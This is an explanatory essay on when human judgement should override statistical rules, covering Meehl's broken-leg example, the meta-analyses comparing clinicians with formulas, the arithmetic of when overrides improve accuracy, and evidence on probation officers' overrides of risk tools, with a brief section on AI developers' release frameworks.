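# Broken-Leg Exceptions: When Should Human Judgement Override a Rule?

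## Rules, judgement and overrides

When a formula and an experienced person disagree about a case, somebody has to decide which to follow. Suppose an equation fitted to the records of a dental school's earlier students predicts that an applicant named Jones will do well, but the dean's committee reads the same file and predicts that Jones will do poorly. Grove and Meehl (1996) used this example in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* against colleagues who claimed to use both methods and saw no need to choose. The school cannot both admit and reject Jones. Grove and Meehl add that in most fields the two methods disagree in a sizable percentage of cases.

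Psychologists call the subject clinical versus statistical prediction, and have studied it since the 1920s. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, wrote the standard book on it in 1954. He concluded that formulas almost always predict at least as well as professionals, but he allowed that people should occasionally ignore a good formula, such as when it predicts that a man who has just broken his leg will go to the cinema that night.

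An actuarial rule is a fixed procedure, derived from past cases with known outcomes, that turns facts about a case into a prediction or decision. The dental school's equation and an insurer's life table are both examples. Recht (2025) points out in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that a tax office also follows a fixed procedure when it grants a credit to everyone below a certain income. In Grove and Meehl's terms, the tax rule is mechanical but not actuarial, because its income limit isn't a forecast based on how often past cases turned out one way or the other.

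Clinical judgement means combining the facts of a case in the head, either alone or by talking with a few others, as the dean's committee does. It is called "clinical" because the early studies involved psychologists and psychiatrists, but the term also covers the judgement of a loan officer or a parole interviewer.

An override sets aside a rule's result in one case but leaves the rule in force for later ones, whereas a revision changes the rule for all later cases. Corrections staff who score offenders with an actuarial tool have a formal power to override it. *Betting Against the Odds*, a 2021 paper on the risk assessment of convicted offenders, describes this power as important but largely understudied. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) mentions an intensive care study in which a specialist who had examined the patients predicted better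 than APACHE-II, a score computed from measures of a patient's health. A doctor who ignored the score for one patient because of such an examination would be overriding it. APACHE-II's successor, APACHE-III, was a revision because it changed the calculation for every patient. It predicted who would survive to leave hospital better than doctors did.

### Combining facts and collecting them

The dispute between formulas and experts is about how to combine facts once they have been gathered. Experts can still gather the facts that a formula combines. For example, an equation can include a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn" as readily as a blood test result.

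Dawes and colleagues describe a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features they considered relevant, then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had therefore found useful information in the slides but failed to combine it into a useful overall rating.

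Meehl asked that the person and the rule work from the same data so that the comparison would be fair. Researchers have often broken this condition, nearly always in the person's favour. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, an equation predicted first-year college grades from two numbers, an aptitude score and the high-school record. Counsellors predicting the same grades had both numbers plus further tests, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades as accurately as the equation did, and men's grades less accurately.

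Dawes and colleagues explain that when a person has more facts than the rule, a win for the rule is clear evidence in its favour, but a win for the person is ambiguous. The person may have combined the facts better or simply had more of them, and in the second case the remedy may be to add the extra facts to the rule. This is roughly what happened between APACHE-II and APACHE-III.

### The record

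The earliest comparison between a rule and expert judgement that Grove and Meehl know of was published in 1928 by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 factors, such as the type of offence and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable for each man, giving each factor equal weight. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, one offended again; of 25 men with fewer than five, 19 did. Grove and Meehl report that prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success but much worse at predicting failure, and that they left many cases undecided, whereas the tally produced a forecast for every man.

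By 1957 Meehl had counted 27 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of a formula. The formula was more accurate in 17 of them, the two were about equal in 10, and the clinicians were more accurate in none.

The largest later review is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that Grove and four colleagues published in full in 2000. It covers 136 studies of health or human behaviour, with outcomes ranging from medical diagnoses to parole violations and bankruptcies. The reviewers counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap in accuracy was reasonably large, roughly that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. Grove and Meehl report that 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 were ties. The eight shared no obvious feature, so they did not point to a field in which professionals do better, as the reviewers had hoped. Experience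 and years of training made little difference. A 2006 review by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues, which Recht summarises, found much the same in 48 comparisons: 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured clinical judgement.

Experts seldom beat formulas in Grove's studies, but nearly half of the studies were ties, so "formulas beat experts" overstates the finding. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because a formula usually costs less to apply than a committee, and because clinicians in most of the studies did no better than tie despite having extra information.

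A formula can also beat human judges and still predict poorly. Dawes and colleagues describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s, where the board followed its interviewer's final recommendation in all but one of 743 decisions. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the interviewers' ratings correlated with the outcomes at 0.06 at best. A model with three variables (type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules in the last year inside) reached 0.22, which is better but still poor. Much of what determines whether a parolee fails, such as which old friends he runs into in the first few days, happens after the forecast.

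### Why rules tend to win

A good part of rules' advantage over human judgement comes from consistency, because people don't always give the same answer to the same facts. The best demonstration is a result that Lewis Goldberg published in 1970. He studied 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using a personality test, and fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements without using the true diagnoses. Each equation copied the clinician's habits, including the flaws, but applied the same weights every time. When Goldberg checked the equations against the actual diagnoses, every one was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The effect is small, but researchers have repeated it in 15 studies.

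Weights matter too, though less than one might expect. People are bad at judging how much each fact should count and at doing the sum. Meehl compared this to a supermarket checkout, where nobody would estimate the bill by glancing at the groceries. But the weights in a formula don't have to be exactly right. Grove and Meehl cite a body of work in which equal or even random weights do remarkably well, and Burgess's plain tally fits with this. Most of the gain seems to come from choosing sensible facts and counting them the same way every time.

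Professionals also often never learn how their cases turned out, whereas statisticians use known outcomes to set every weight in a rule. Giving professionals this feedback helps less than one would hope. In a 1965 study, Goldberg told his judges after each of 861 trials whether they had been right, and they were still much less accurate than an equation that gave four variables equal weight. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* (2024), a study of treatment for self-injury, similarly found no evidence that therapists' forecasts improved as they treated more patients, or that the forecasts they felt surer of were more often right. The therapists were right about 63% of the time and the machine-learning model 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

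Recht offers a more basic explanation, which is that the scoring nearly settles the result in advance. Take all the applicants whose recorded facts are identical, and suppose that a share q of them go on to succeed. A forecaster gives each of them the same probability p. One common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0 and a lower score is better. The average score for the group is

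q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

and this is smallest when p equals q. The best possible forecast is therefore the group's own success rate, and a table of past cases is a direct estimate of that rate.

Inconsistency makes forecasts less accurate even when they are unbiased. In a hypothetical group of 100 identical applicants, 80 succeed. A rule that forecasts a 0.8 chance of success for each of them has a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A committee that forecasts 0.7 for half of them and 0.9 for the other half, depending on the day, is right on average but scores 0.17.

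Recht states explicitly that the argument requires a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable facts, success measured on average, and a future that resembles the past. He regards the contest as rigged because anyone who accepts these terms has more or less accepted the formula. That seems right, but it does not explain the whole record. The derivation covers people who have the same facts as the rule. Someone who knows a further relevant fact can in principle do better than q, and in most of Grove's studies the clinicians did know further facts. They rarely benefited from them, an empirical finding that the algebra does not predict.

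### A measure of ranking

Many comparisons of rules and people report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a method ranks cases by risk. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health* (Zhu, Pan and Zhao, 2025) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen child who came to harm had a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen child who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is a perfect ranking. By the convention the paper follows, a value of about 0.71 or higher counts as a large effect.

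Bonadia, Cacciamani Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*, used 361,927 emergency visits to a Rome hospital to compare the urgency category that the triage nurse chose with five standard scores calculated mainly from vital signs. They tested how well each predicted death or admission to intensive care within 24 hours, which happened in 1.17% of visits. The best score, ViEWS, had an AUC of 0.875, meaning that it rates a random patient who deteriorated as riskier than a random patient who did not about seven times in eight. The nurses effectively tied with it at 0.872 and did better than the other four scores.

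AUC measures only how well a method ranks patients. It averages over every possible cut-off, but a hospital has to pick one, and two methods with practically equal AUCs can differ a good deal at the chosen cut-off. The nurses' top category caught about 60% of the patients who deteriorated, and 16.7% of the patients in that category deteriorated. At the ViEWS cut-off that catches the same share, only 10.6% of flagged patients deteriorated, so using the score would have raised many more false alarms to catch as many of them. The nurses could see the patient's distress and general appearance, which the scores did not include.

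Rome's triage system is also only partly a matter of free judgement, since nurses work within a regional scheme that lists the signs to look for. In child protection, this kind of mix of rules and judgement is called structured clinical judgement: a guideline lists the factors to consider, and the practitioner makes the final decision. Zhu and colleagues pooled 28 studies and found that such tools ranked children better than actuarial tools, which had an AUC of 0.662. An earlier meta-analysis, published by Claudia van der Put and colleagues in 2017, found that actuarial tools did best. Pooled figures like these compare tools across different studies and different children, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison on the same cases.

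### Rules for releasing AI models

Companies that build advanced AI models have written rules for the release decision, the choice of whether, to whom and with what safeguards to make a model available. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve companies with such a policy in its December 2025 version, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a recent example. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to somebody making a biological weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an "if-then" structure in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier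 Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards, and a second threshold then determines whether the model is safe enough to deploy or train further. In Grove and Meehl's vocabulary, a safety framework is at most a mechanical rule. There are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to derive the thresholds, so experts set them by judgement, and the 136 studies do not directly show how far to trust the result.

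## Meehl's broken leg and the arithmetic of overriding

In 1957 Meehl published a short paper called *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* and rejected both "always" and "never" as answers. In his example, a sociologist has an equation that uses a person's age, academic subject and introversion score to predict whether they will go to the cinema. It gives Professor X a 0.90 chance of going tonight. The family doctor then reports that Professor X has just broken his leg, and no sensible sociologist would stick to the 0.90.

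Meehl told the story at least three times, with different details. In Recht's summary of Meehl's 1954 book, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. In Grove and Meehl's version, the equation gives a probability of 0.84, and the professor is in a hip cast with a fractured femur.

The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare. Meehl imagined that the sociologist had built it on 500 people and checked it on another 250, and that none of the 750 had a broken leg. Nobody can estimate the weight of a fact that never occurs in the data. Two or three cases wouldn't have helped much, since the estimate would be unreliable and the extra term would hardly change the equation's average accuracy. Even a well-made rule will leave out some rare facts if it comes from a limited set of past cases.

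The sociologist can still rely on the doctor's news, because wide experience supports it. A broken leg, like many other injuries and illnesses, keeps people from moving around, and so from going to the cinema and doing many other things. Most people have seen someone with such an injury miss work, a wedding or a football match, so nobody needs a separate study of cinemas.

A broken-leg exception is a rare fact that the rule leaves out and that has a clear, strong and well-established effect on the outcome. A false exception is a case where a person overrides a rule that was right. The two can feel exactly the same at the moment of decision, which is why Meehl tried to explain what makes the broken leg so convincing.

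### Four conditions

He gave four reasons why the leg may defeat the equation:

1. The break is an objective fact. Anyone who takes the trouble can check it, and two doctors looking at the same X-ray will agree.
2. It correlates almost perfectly with being unable to get about. The evidence comes from an enormous number of people, and observers accept it whatever their training.
3. It doesn't interact with other facts, meaning that its effect is the same whatever else is true of the person. A broken leg immobilises men and women alike, and supporters of every political party.
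4. The prediction needs no doubtful theory. Common observation is enough to get from the broken leg to the empty cinema seat.

Meehl's contrasting case is a patient called Jones, to whom a formula gives a probability of 0.75. To fill in the details, suppose the formula predicts that Jones will complete a course of psychotherapy. His clinician hears one of his dreams, concludes that he unconsciously fears the therapist, and predicts that he will drop out.

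The clinician may be right, but the evidence fails on every count. Two clinicians who hear the same dream may interpret it differently, so the fear isn't an objective fact. Even if the fear is real, many frightened patients stay in treatment. Its effect probably also depends on the rest of the case, since fear could drive one patient away and leave another too timid to quit. Finally, inferring the fear from the dream requires a theory of dreams that many psychologists reject.

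These weaknesses compound. Suppose the clinician interprets dreams correctly six times in ten, and six in ten patients with this fear drop out. If the interpretation is wrong, Jones keeps the 0.25 chance of dropping out that the formula implies. His overall chance of dropping out is then

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.46.

The patient is still more likely to stay than to drop out. The clinician's information should shift the forecast considerably, but it should not change a yes-or-no prediction. If the clinician were 99% sure of the fear, and 99% of patients with it dropped out, the same calculation would give a 0.98 probability of dropping out, enough to reverse the prediction, as with Professor X's broken leg.

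Grove and Meehl later condensed the four conditions into near certainty that the fact is present and near certainty about what follows from it. They add that predictions of human behaviour usually lack both. Clinicians often have private information, meaning facts the decision-maker can see but the rule does not use, though most of it resembles the dream example more than the broken leg.

### The clinician's reply and the actuary's answer

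*Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a journal review of Meehl's contribution, credits him with dissecting the logic of clinical inference even-handedly. The 1957 paper gives the clinician a serious reply, which is that a probability need not be a frequency. A juror may be nearly certain that a defendant wrote a letter because the handwriting, the postmark and a private nickname all point to him. Nobody has counted how often people in that position turn out to be the author. The juror weighs how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, which seems perfectly rational. A clinician who has spent many hours with Jones could claim to be doing the same.

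The actuary can accept all of this and still check the clinician's record. Each judgement may be about one person, but a clinician makes many of them, and they turn out right or wrong. The actuary can list every case in which the clinician went against the formula and count the successes. If the clinician answers that some of these judgements were much surer than others, the actuary can ask for a confidence rating before each outcome is known and count the successes at each level. Meehl had already made this argument in 1954. In a passage that Recht quotes, he wrote that however a clinician arrives at a guess, "we can check up on him actuarially."

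The answer is strong because it assumes nothing about how clinicians think. Their evidence can be a dream, a tone of voice or a hunch, and the clinic can check the record to see whether it helps. The clinic can even build a good record into a rule. If a clinician's overrides usually succeed when she rates her confidence at nine or ten out of ten, the clinic can follow the formula except when she gives such a rating. But confidence ratings may be useless, as they seem to have been for the therapists in the self-injury trial.

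One practical limit on keeping score is that genuine exceptions are rare. A professional who sees 400 cases a year and meets an exception in one of every 200 would need ten years to collect 20. Twenty is about the smallest useful number, since someone tossing a coin would get at least 15 of 20 right about one time in fifty. A clinic would therefore have to pool the records of several people.

Decisions can also hide the outcomes needed to judge them. If a parole board overrides a favourable score and keeps a man in prison, nobody finds out whether he would have offended again if released. Such mistakes never appear in the board's record, though newspapers may report a crime by someone it wrongly released.

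A professional with no track record has little reason to expect to be an exception. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies of five clinicians each, in which only one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. Any clinician might be among the best, but it would take evidence to show it.

Meehl's paper ends with an interim rule. In most cases, people will use their own judgement because no formula exists. When a formula exists and disagrees with their judgement, they should follow their judgement if the situation is "as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom."

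### The claim that everyone is unique

Some clinicians reject this rule because they think statistics about groups do not apply to individuals. Gordon Allport, a personality psychologist, made this argument in 1942 in a passage that Recht quotes. Suppose 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again. Allport argued that a particular delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of offending again, but is either certain to or certain not to, depending on the pattern of his own life. He thought anyone who knew all the causes could predict the outcome.

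Even if Allport is right about causes, the conclusion wouldn't help anybody make a decision, since nobody knows all of them. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient considering a risky operation who wants to know how often it works and how many people die from it. It would be a very poor answer if the surgeon said that the patient was unique and percentages were irrelevant.

In their other example, a dictator forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette once and offers a choice of two revolvers. One revolver has one live round in its six chambers and the other has five. The game won't be repeated, so there will be no average, but any prisoner who wants to live will pick the revolver with one round. The frequency is clearly a good guide to this single decision, even though the prisoner will either live or die.

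The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, whom Recht also quotes, pointed out in 1952 that the objection undermines clinical experience too. If patients had nothing in common, a doctor couldn't learn how to treat one by treating others.

A related and real problem is how to choose the group from which to take a frequency, which statisticians call the reference class. Grove and Meehl illustrate the problem with Meehl's own chance of dying within the year. An actuary would start with white men aged 75. Meehl's damaged heart valve raises the figure, his daily five-mile walk lowers it, and an enlarged left ventricle raises it again. Each figure is a correct frequency for its group. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest group that still has enough members for a stable frequency. Grove and Meehl find this incomplete, because stability is a matter of degree and groups shrink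 quickly as facts are added. Ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups.

On this view, the broken leg does not support Allport. Professor X belongs to two relevant groups, people with his score on the equation and people who cannot walk. The second group has a far more extreme and better-established rate of staying at home, so it should determine the forecast. The sociologist overrides the equation because Professor X is like other people with broken legs, not because he is unique. Everybody is unique, so if uniqueness justified an override, it would justify one in every case.

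Grove and Meehl take seriously one version of the worry, that many kinds of fact, each rare, could together affect a sizable share of cases. If 100 different facts each turned up independently in one case in a thousand, about 9.5% of cases would have at least one. A rule could then miss something important quite often, even though its designer was right to leave out each fact individually. This is probably the best general argument for allowing overrides, but each of the 100 facts would still need a plain and well-established effect to justify one. A fact that keeps recurring is also a reason to revise the rule.

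Recht reopened the argument about individuals in 2025. He doesn't fully agree with Allport, and thinks it too strong to say that nobody can ever infer anything from membership of a group. He again objects that scoring by averages all but determines the winner in advance, which he calls "metrical determinism". He argues that people subject to a decision care more about its effect on them than about its effect on the average, and that a doctor or a judge may consider benefits that the score leaves out.

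The revolver example seems to answer part of this objection. A prisoner who cares only about his own survival still wants the method with the better average, because he can't tell in advance whether it will fail in his case. The point about omitted benefits is stronger. A parole board might release a dying man out of mercy, and a count of reoffences would not include the good this did. But mercy is a reason to act differently on a forecast that may well be accurate, so this case is closer to a disagreement about how to weigh outcomes than to a broken-leg exception.

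### Departures over cost, and cases with no formula

Suppose a formula gives a patient with chest pain a 3% chance of a heart attack. The hospital's rule is to send home anyone below 5%, but the doctor keeps him overnight because a missed heart attack is so much worse than a wasted bed. This is formally an override, but the doctor hasn't noticed anything the formula missed and may fully accept the 3%. She thinks the 5% cut-off is too high, and if she is right, it is too high for every patient with the same score.

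Personality measurement notes from the University of Minnesota point out that designers can build costs and benefits into an algorithm, and put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks clinicians weigh them better. This seems fair for costs that are the same from case to case. It is harder to apply to a patient with an unusual concern, such as a dread of hospitals, unless somebody asks him about it and enters the answer into the algorithm.

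A clinician who has no formula for a task isn't overriding one. Grove and Meehl say that clinicians obviously can't use an equation or table they don't have, and that this counts neither for nor against formulas. Sometimes a good theory can take the place of past cases, as when physicists predicted that the first atomic bomb would explode.

A clinic that lacks a formula can develop one, however. Grove and Meehl suggest that it could pool its experts' opinions into a formal procedure, or have a trainee tally hits and misses until a few hundred cases have accumulated. After that, a clinician who disagrees with the procedure needs a reason to think the case is an exception.

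### When overriding improves accuracy

Meehl's four conditions describe an exception that nobody would dispute. Most arguments for an override are weaker, and "very, very seldom" is imprecise. To see how good an override has to be, one can count the mistakes it corrects and the correct verdicts it overturns.

Let a be the probability that the rule is right. The person overrides a share h of the rule's errors and a share f of its correct verdicts. In a yes-or-no decision, reversing a wrong verdict always makes it right, and reversing a right one always makes it wrong. The probability of a correct final verdict is therefore

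a − af + (1 − a)h.

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)h is greater than af, or in other words if

h/f > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the odds that the rule is correct. A rule that is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so the person must be more than nine times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right.

A rule with that accuracy gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and 100 wrong. A person who is good at finding errors might override half of the wrong verdicts (h = 0.5), which corrects 50 of them. If the person also overrides a tenth of the correct verdicts (f = 0.1), 90 of those become wrong, and the number of correct verdicts falls from 900 to 860. If f is only 0.02, the person spoils 18 correct verdicts, and the number rises to 932.

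These two people catch the same errors. They differ only in their false exceptions, and the break-even point is an f of about 0.056. Either person could easily miss the difference, because both have 50 true stories of saving a case from the formula, and people remember such stories. Grove and Meehl quote the nineteenth-century logician William Stanley Jevons on this: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss."

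The requirement becomes much harsher as the rule improves:

| Rule's accuracy (a) | h/f must exceed | Highest tolerable f if the person catches half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 75% | 3 | 17% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

A poor rule is easy to improve on, but even a perceptive person will usually do harm by overriding a very good one, because almost all the verdicts they could change are already correct. Doctors face the same difficulty when they test for a rare disease. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of 1,000 people, one of whom is ill, and a test that gives a false alarm for 1% of the healthy. The test flags about 11 people, ten of whom are well, so a positive result means only about a 9% chance of illness. Similarly, if a rule were right 999 times in 1,000, a person who spotted its one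 error but also mistook 1% of its correct verdicts for errors would be wrong in about ten overrides out of eleven.

A person deciding when to override a rule is in effect running a diagnostic test for the rule's errors. In *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, Vrieze gives the share of people whom a test classifies correctly as Pα + Qβ. Here P is the share who have the condition, α is the share of those whom the test detects, Q is the share without the condition, and β is the share of those whom the test correctly clears. If the "condition" is an error by the rule, then P is 1 − a and Q is a, where a is the rule's accuracy. α is h, the share of the rule's errors that the person overrides, and β is 1 − f, where f is the share of the rule's correct calls that the person overrides. The formula becomes (1 − a)h + a(1 − f), which is the accuracy after overriding.

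### Overriding selectively

The inequality also shows why being good at a job isn't enough to justify overriding a rule. Suppose a professional is right in 80% of cases, her mistakes are independent of the rule's, and she overrides the 90% rule whenever she disagrees with it. She will catch 80% of its errors but also reverse 20% of its correct verdicts. The ratio of these rates is 4, below the required 9. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, because her own judgement now decides every case.

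She could still help by overriding the rule only when she has unusually strong evidence. She might then catch 20 of the rule's 100 errors and spoil only 9 of its 900 correct verdicts. Her ratio would be 20, and the number of correct verdicts would rise from 900 to 911. She can therefore improve slightly on the rule despite being less accurate than it overall, but only if she knows which of her disagreements to trust.

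The same test works for a single fact, using the rule's odds for the case at hand. Professor X starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the cinema. If one in a hundred people with his score would go despite a broken leg, the odds become 99 to 1 against. To shift the odds that far, a broken leg must be about 890 times as common among those who stay at home as among those who go. Jones starts at 3 to 1 in favour of completing therapy. If his clinician has noticed a sign that is twice as common among dropouts as among other patients, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1. His chance of staying falls from 0.75 to 0.6, so the sign is useful but doesn't reverse the prediction.

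Grove and Meehl apply similar reasoning to real clinicians. When a clinician and the formula agree, they are right equally often, so a clinician who was right in most disagreements would be more accurate overall. Comparative studies hardly ever find that clinicians are more accurate, so Grove and Meehl infer that clinicians' broken-leg overrides tend to be wrong. This inference is slightly too strong, because nearly half of the 136 studies were ties. When the two methods tie on yes-or-no predictions, the clinician must have been right in about half of the disagreements.

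Grove and Meehl also see another gap in it. A clinician's good overrides could be hidden among a larger number of disagreements that happen because she weighs the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose that in the 1,000 cases she disagrees with the formula 120 times. In 20 of these she has seen something like a broken leg, and she is right in 16. In the other 100 she is merely being inconsistent, and is right in 30. Her total is 872, which is worse than the formula's 900. Giving up only the 20 special overrides would lower her total to 860, while giving up only the other 100 would raise it to 912.

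So clinicians can have a poor overall record and still be good at spotting exceptions. Grove and Meehl propose that, if research bears this out, clinicians should accept that the equation generally does better and depart from it only for a clear broken leg, with a high threshold. In 1996 they knew of no study that had addressed the question, but researchers have since measured how overrides turn out.

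These calculations all assume a yes-or-no decision. With more options, a person can see that the rule is wrong and still choose a wrong answer. If a doctor catches half the errors of a 90% accurate diagnostic rule, but finds the right diagnosis in only 60% of the cases she catches, she corrects 30 diagnoses per 1,000 patients instead of 50. The highest tolerable f drops from 5.6% to 3.3%.

### When one error costs more than the other

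Counting correct verdicts treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. At a hypothetical port, a rule clears or holds each shipment of food. Of 1,000 shipments, 100 are contaminated. The rule holds 50 of these and clears the other 50. It clears 850 of the 900 safe shipments and holds the other 50. It is right 90% of the time, as before.

Now suppose that wrongly clearing a shipment costs 20 times as much as wrongly holding one. Counting a needless hold as one unit, the rule's mistakes cost 50 × 20 + 50 = 1,050. Holding every shipment would cost only 900, although it would give the right verdict in just 100 cases out of 1,000. (This takes for granted that costs simply add up. A port that held everything might cause a food shortage, which would be far worse than 900 separate delays.)

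An inspector might conclude that the stakes are too high for a mechanical rule and that somebody should use discretion. But the calculation supports a stricter rule. If p is the probability that a shipment is contaminated, clearing it has an expected cost of 20p and holding it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Holding is cheaper whenever p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The shipments that the rule clears are contaminated 5.6% of the time on average, so the port is clearing too many. If the rule is based on a risk score, the port can lower the cut-off. Suppose that the new cut-off clears 500 shipments, of which five are contaminated:

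| Policy | Contaminated shipments cleared | Safe shipments held | Correct verdicts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 50 | 50 | 900 | 1,050 |
| Hold everything | 0 | 900 | 100 | 900 |
| Stricter cut-off | 5 | 405 | 590 | 505 |

The stricter rule makes many more mistakes than the original but costs less than half as much, and nobody had to notice anything special about a particular shipment to achieve that saving.

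Costs enter the test for overriding in the same way. Let C be the cost of the kind of error that the override corrects, and D the cost of the kind that it risks creating. Overriding reduces the total cost only if

h/f > (a/(1 − a)) × (D/C),

where a, h and f now refer only to the verdicts that the person may reverse. Consider an inspector who may hold shipments that the original rule has cleared. Those verdicts are right 850 times and wrong 50 times, so the odds are 17 to 1. The error she corrects costs 20 and the one she risks costs 1, which brings the required ratio down to 17/20, or 0.85.

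Someone who picked shipments at random would have a ratio of 1 and would pass. Her overrides would save money, and she might well credit her own judgement, but they would save money only because they made a lax rule a little stricter. Under the stricter cut-off, the odds that a clearance is right are 99 to 1 and the required ratio is about 5, so she would need some ability to tell bad shipments from good ones.

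Overriding in the other direction, by clearing a shipment that the original rule holds, is much harder to justify. Half of the 100 shipments it holds are contaminated, and clearing a contaminated shipment is 20 times as bad as holding a safe one. To justify overriding, an inspector would therefore have to be more than 20 times as likely to clear a safe shipment as a contaminated one.

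## How often professionals see exceptions that are not there

Most studies of formulas and experts have the two work separately, so they don't show what happens when a professional sees the formula's answer and may reject it. Testing this means giving professionals the formula's answer for each case, letting them make the final decision, and comparing their accuracy with that of the formula alone. If professionals were good at recognising broken-leg exceptions, their final decisions would be more accurate than the formula's.

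### Two early experiments

Twenty-nine clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from personality-test profiles, and Goldberg later turned their judgements into equations in *Man versus Model of Man*. Goldberg also devised a simple formula, now called the Goldberg Rule, which adds some of the test's scores, subtracts others and compares the total with a fixed cut-off. The rule was right about 70% of the time, and none of the 29 clinicians did as well. Goldberg then gave judges the rule's result for each patient and let them use it as they liked. They improved a little, but every one of them would have done better by always following the rule.

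The psychologists Dano Leli and Susan Filskov ran a similar test in the 1980s, with a rule that detected progressive brain damage from intelligence-test results. The rule was right in 83% of new cases. Among clinicians who saw its results, inexperienced ones were right in 68% of cases and experienced ones in 75%. Both groups did better than colleagues who worked without the rule, apparently to the extent that they relied on it. But for every 100 patients, even the experienced clinicians wrongly overrode the rule eight more times than they rightly overrode it.

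Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed this work in the journal *Science* in 1989. They concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a rule find too many exceptions, and so change more verdicts wrongly than rightly. They thought clinicians might gain an advantage by overriding more sparingly, but admitted that the research was limited and that nobody had studied this properly.

The clinicians in these experiments saw only the test results that the rule used. They never met the patients and had no private information, so they could not have noticed anything like the broken leg in Meehl's example. They could only weigh the same facts differently, which people do badly. A fairer test would use professionals who have information that the rule leaves out.

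### Offender risk tools

Most of the later evidence comes from probation services, because many of their risk tools have an override built in. An officer interviews an offender, reads the file and fills in the tool, which gives a risk level. The officer may then move the person to a higher or lower level. Researchers can check whether the original or the adjusted levels better match who reoffends. They need many cases to do this, because a risk level is a kind of probability and no single case can prove it wrong.

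*A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight such tools, used with adults and young people. In studies that analysed overridden offenders separately, the pooled AUC was 0.674 for the original risk levels and 0.593 for the adjusted ones. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.638 to 0.711 and 0.540 to 0.646, barely overlap.

This fall in AUC is partly an artefact, because an AUC calculated only among overridden people measures how well officers ranked them against one another, not whether the whole group deserved to move up. Suppose officers found 100 people with low scores who were all dangerous, and moved them all to the top level. They would all have the same level, so the AUC within the group would fall to 0.5, the value for a coin toss, even though every override was right.

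Studies that include everyone avoid this problem, because moving truly dangerous people above the rest would then raise the AUC. Most of these studies found that overrides reduced accuracy. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012), in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*, examined the LS/CMI, a tool many Canadian services use. They found that overrides made it less accurate, especially for sex offenders, whose risk levels the assessors raised too much. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, a study of the Ontario version of the tool, also found that adjusted levels generally predicted worse than unadjusted ones.

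*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people supervised by US federal probation officers, one of the largest samples in this research. The federal tool scores each person from 0 to 18 using 15 factors and assigns one of four risk levels. Under federal policy, overrides should be relatively rare, but officers changed the level of 10.6% of people, and fewer than 1% of these changes lowered it. Almost half of the overridden people had started at the lowest level. Within two years, police had arrested 15.0% of them for a new offence, compared with 18.9% of the whole sample, so officers were mostly giving extra supervision to people who were safer than average.

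Among overridden people, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Officers' misjudgements of individuals explain only part of this fall, because nearly half of the overrides applied a standing policy that allowed officers to raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offence. They moved 93% of these people to the top level. The policy is closer to a crude second rule than to an exception for an individual. For the 13,228 discretionary overrides, which each required a written reason and a supervisor's approval, the AUC fell only from 0.67 to 0.63.

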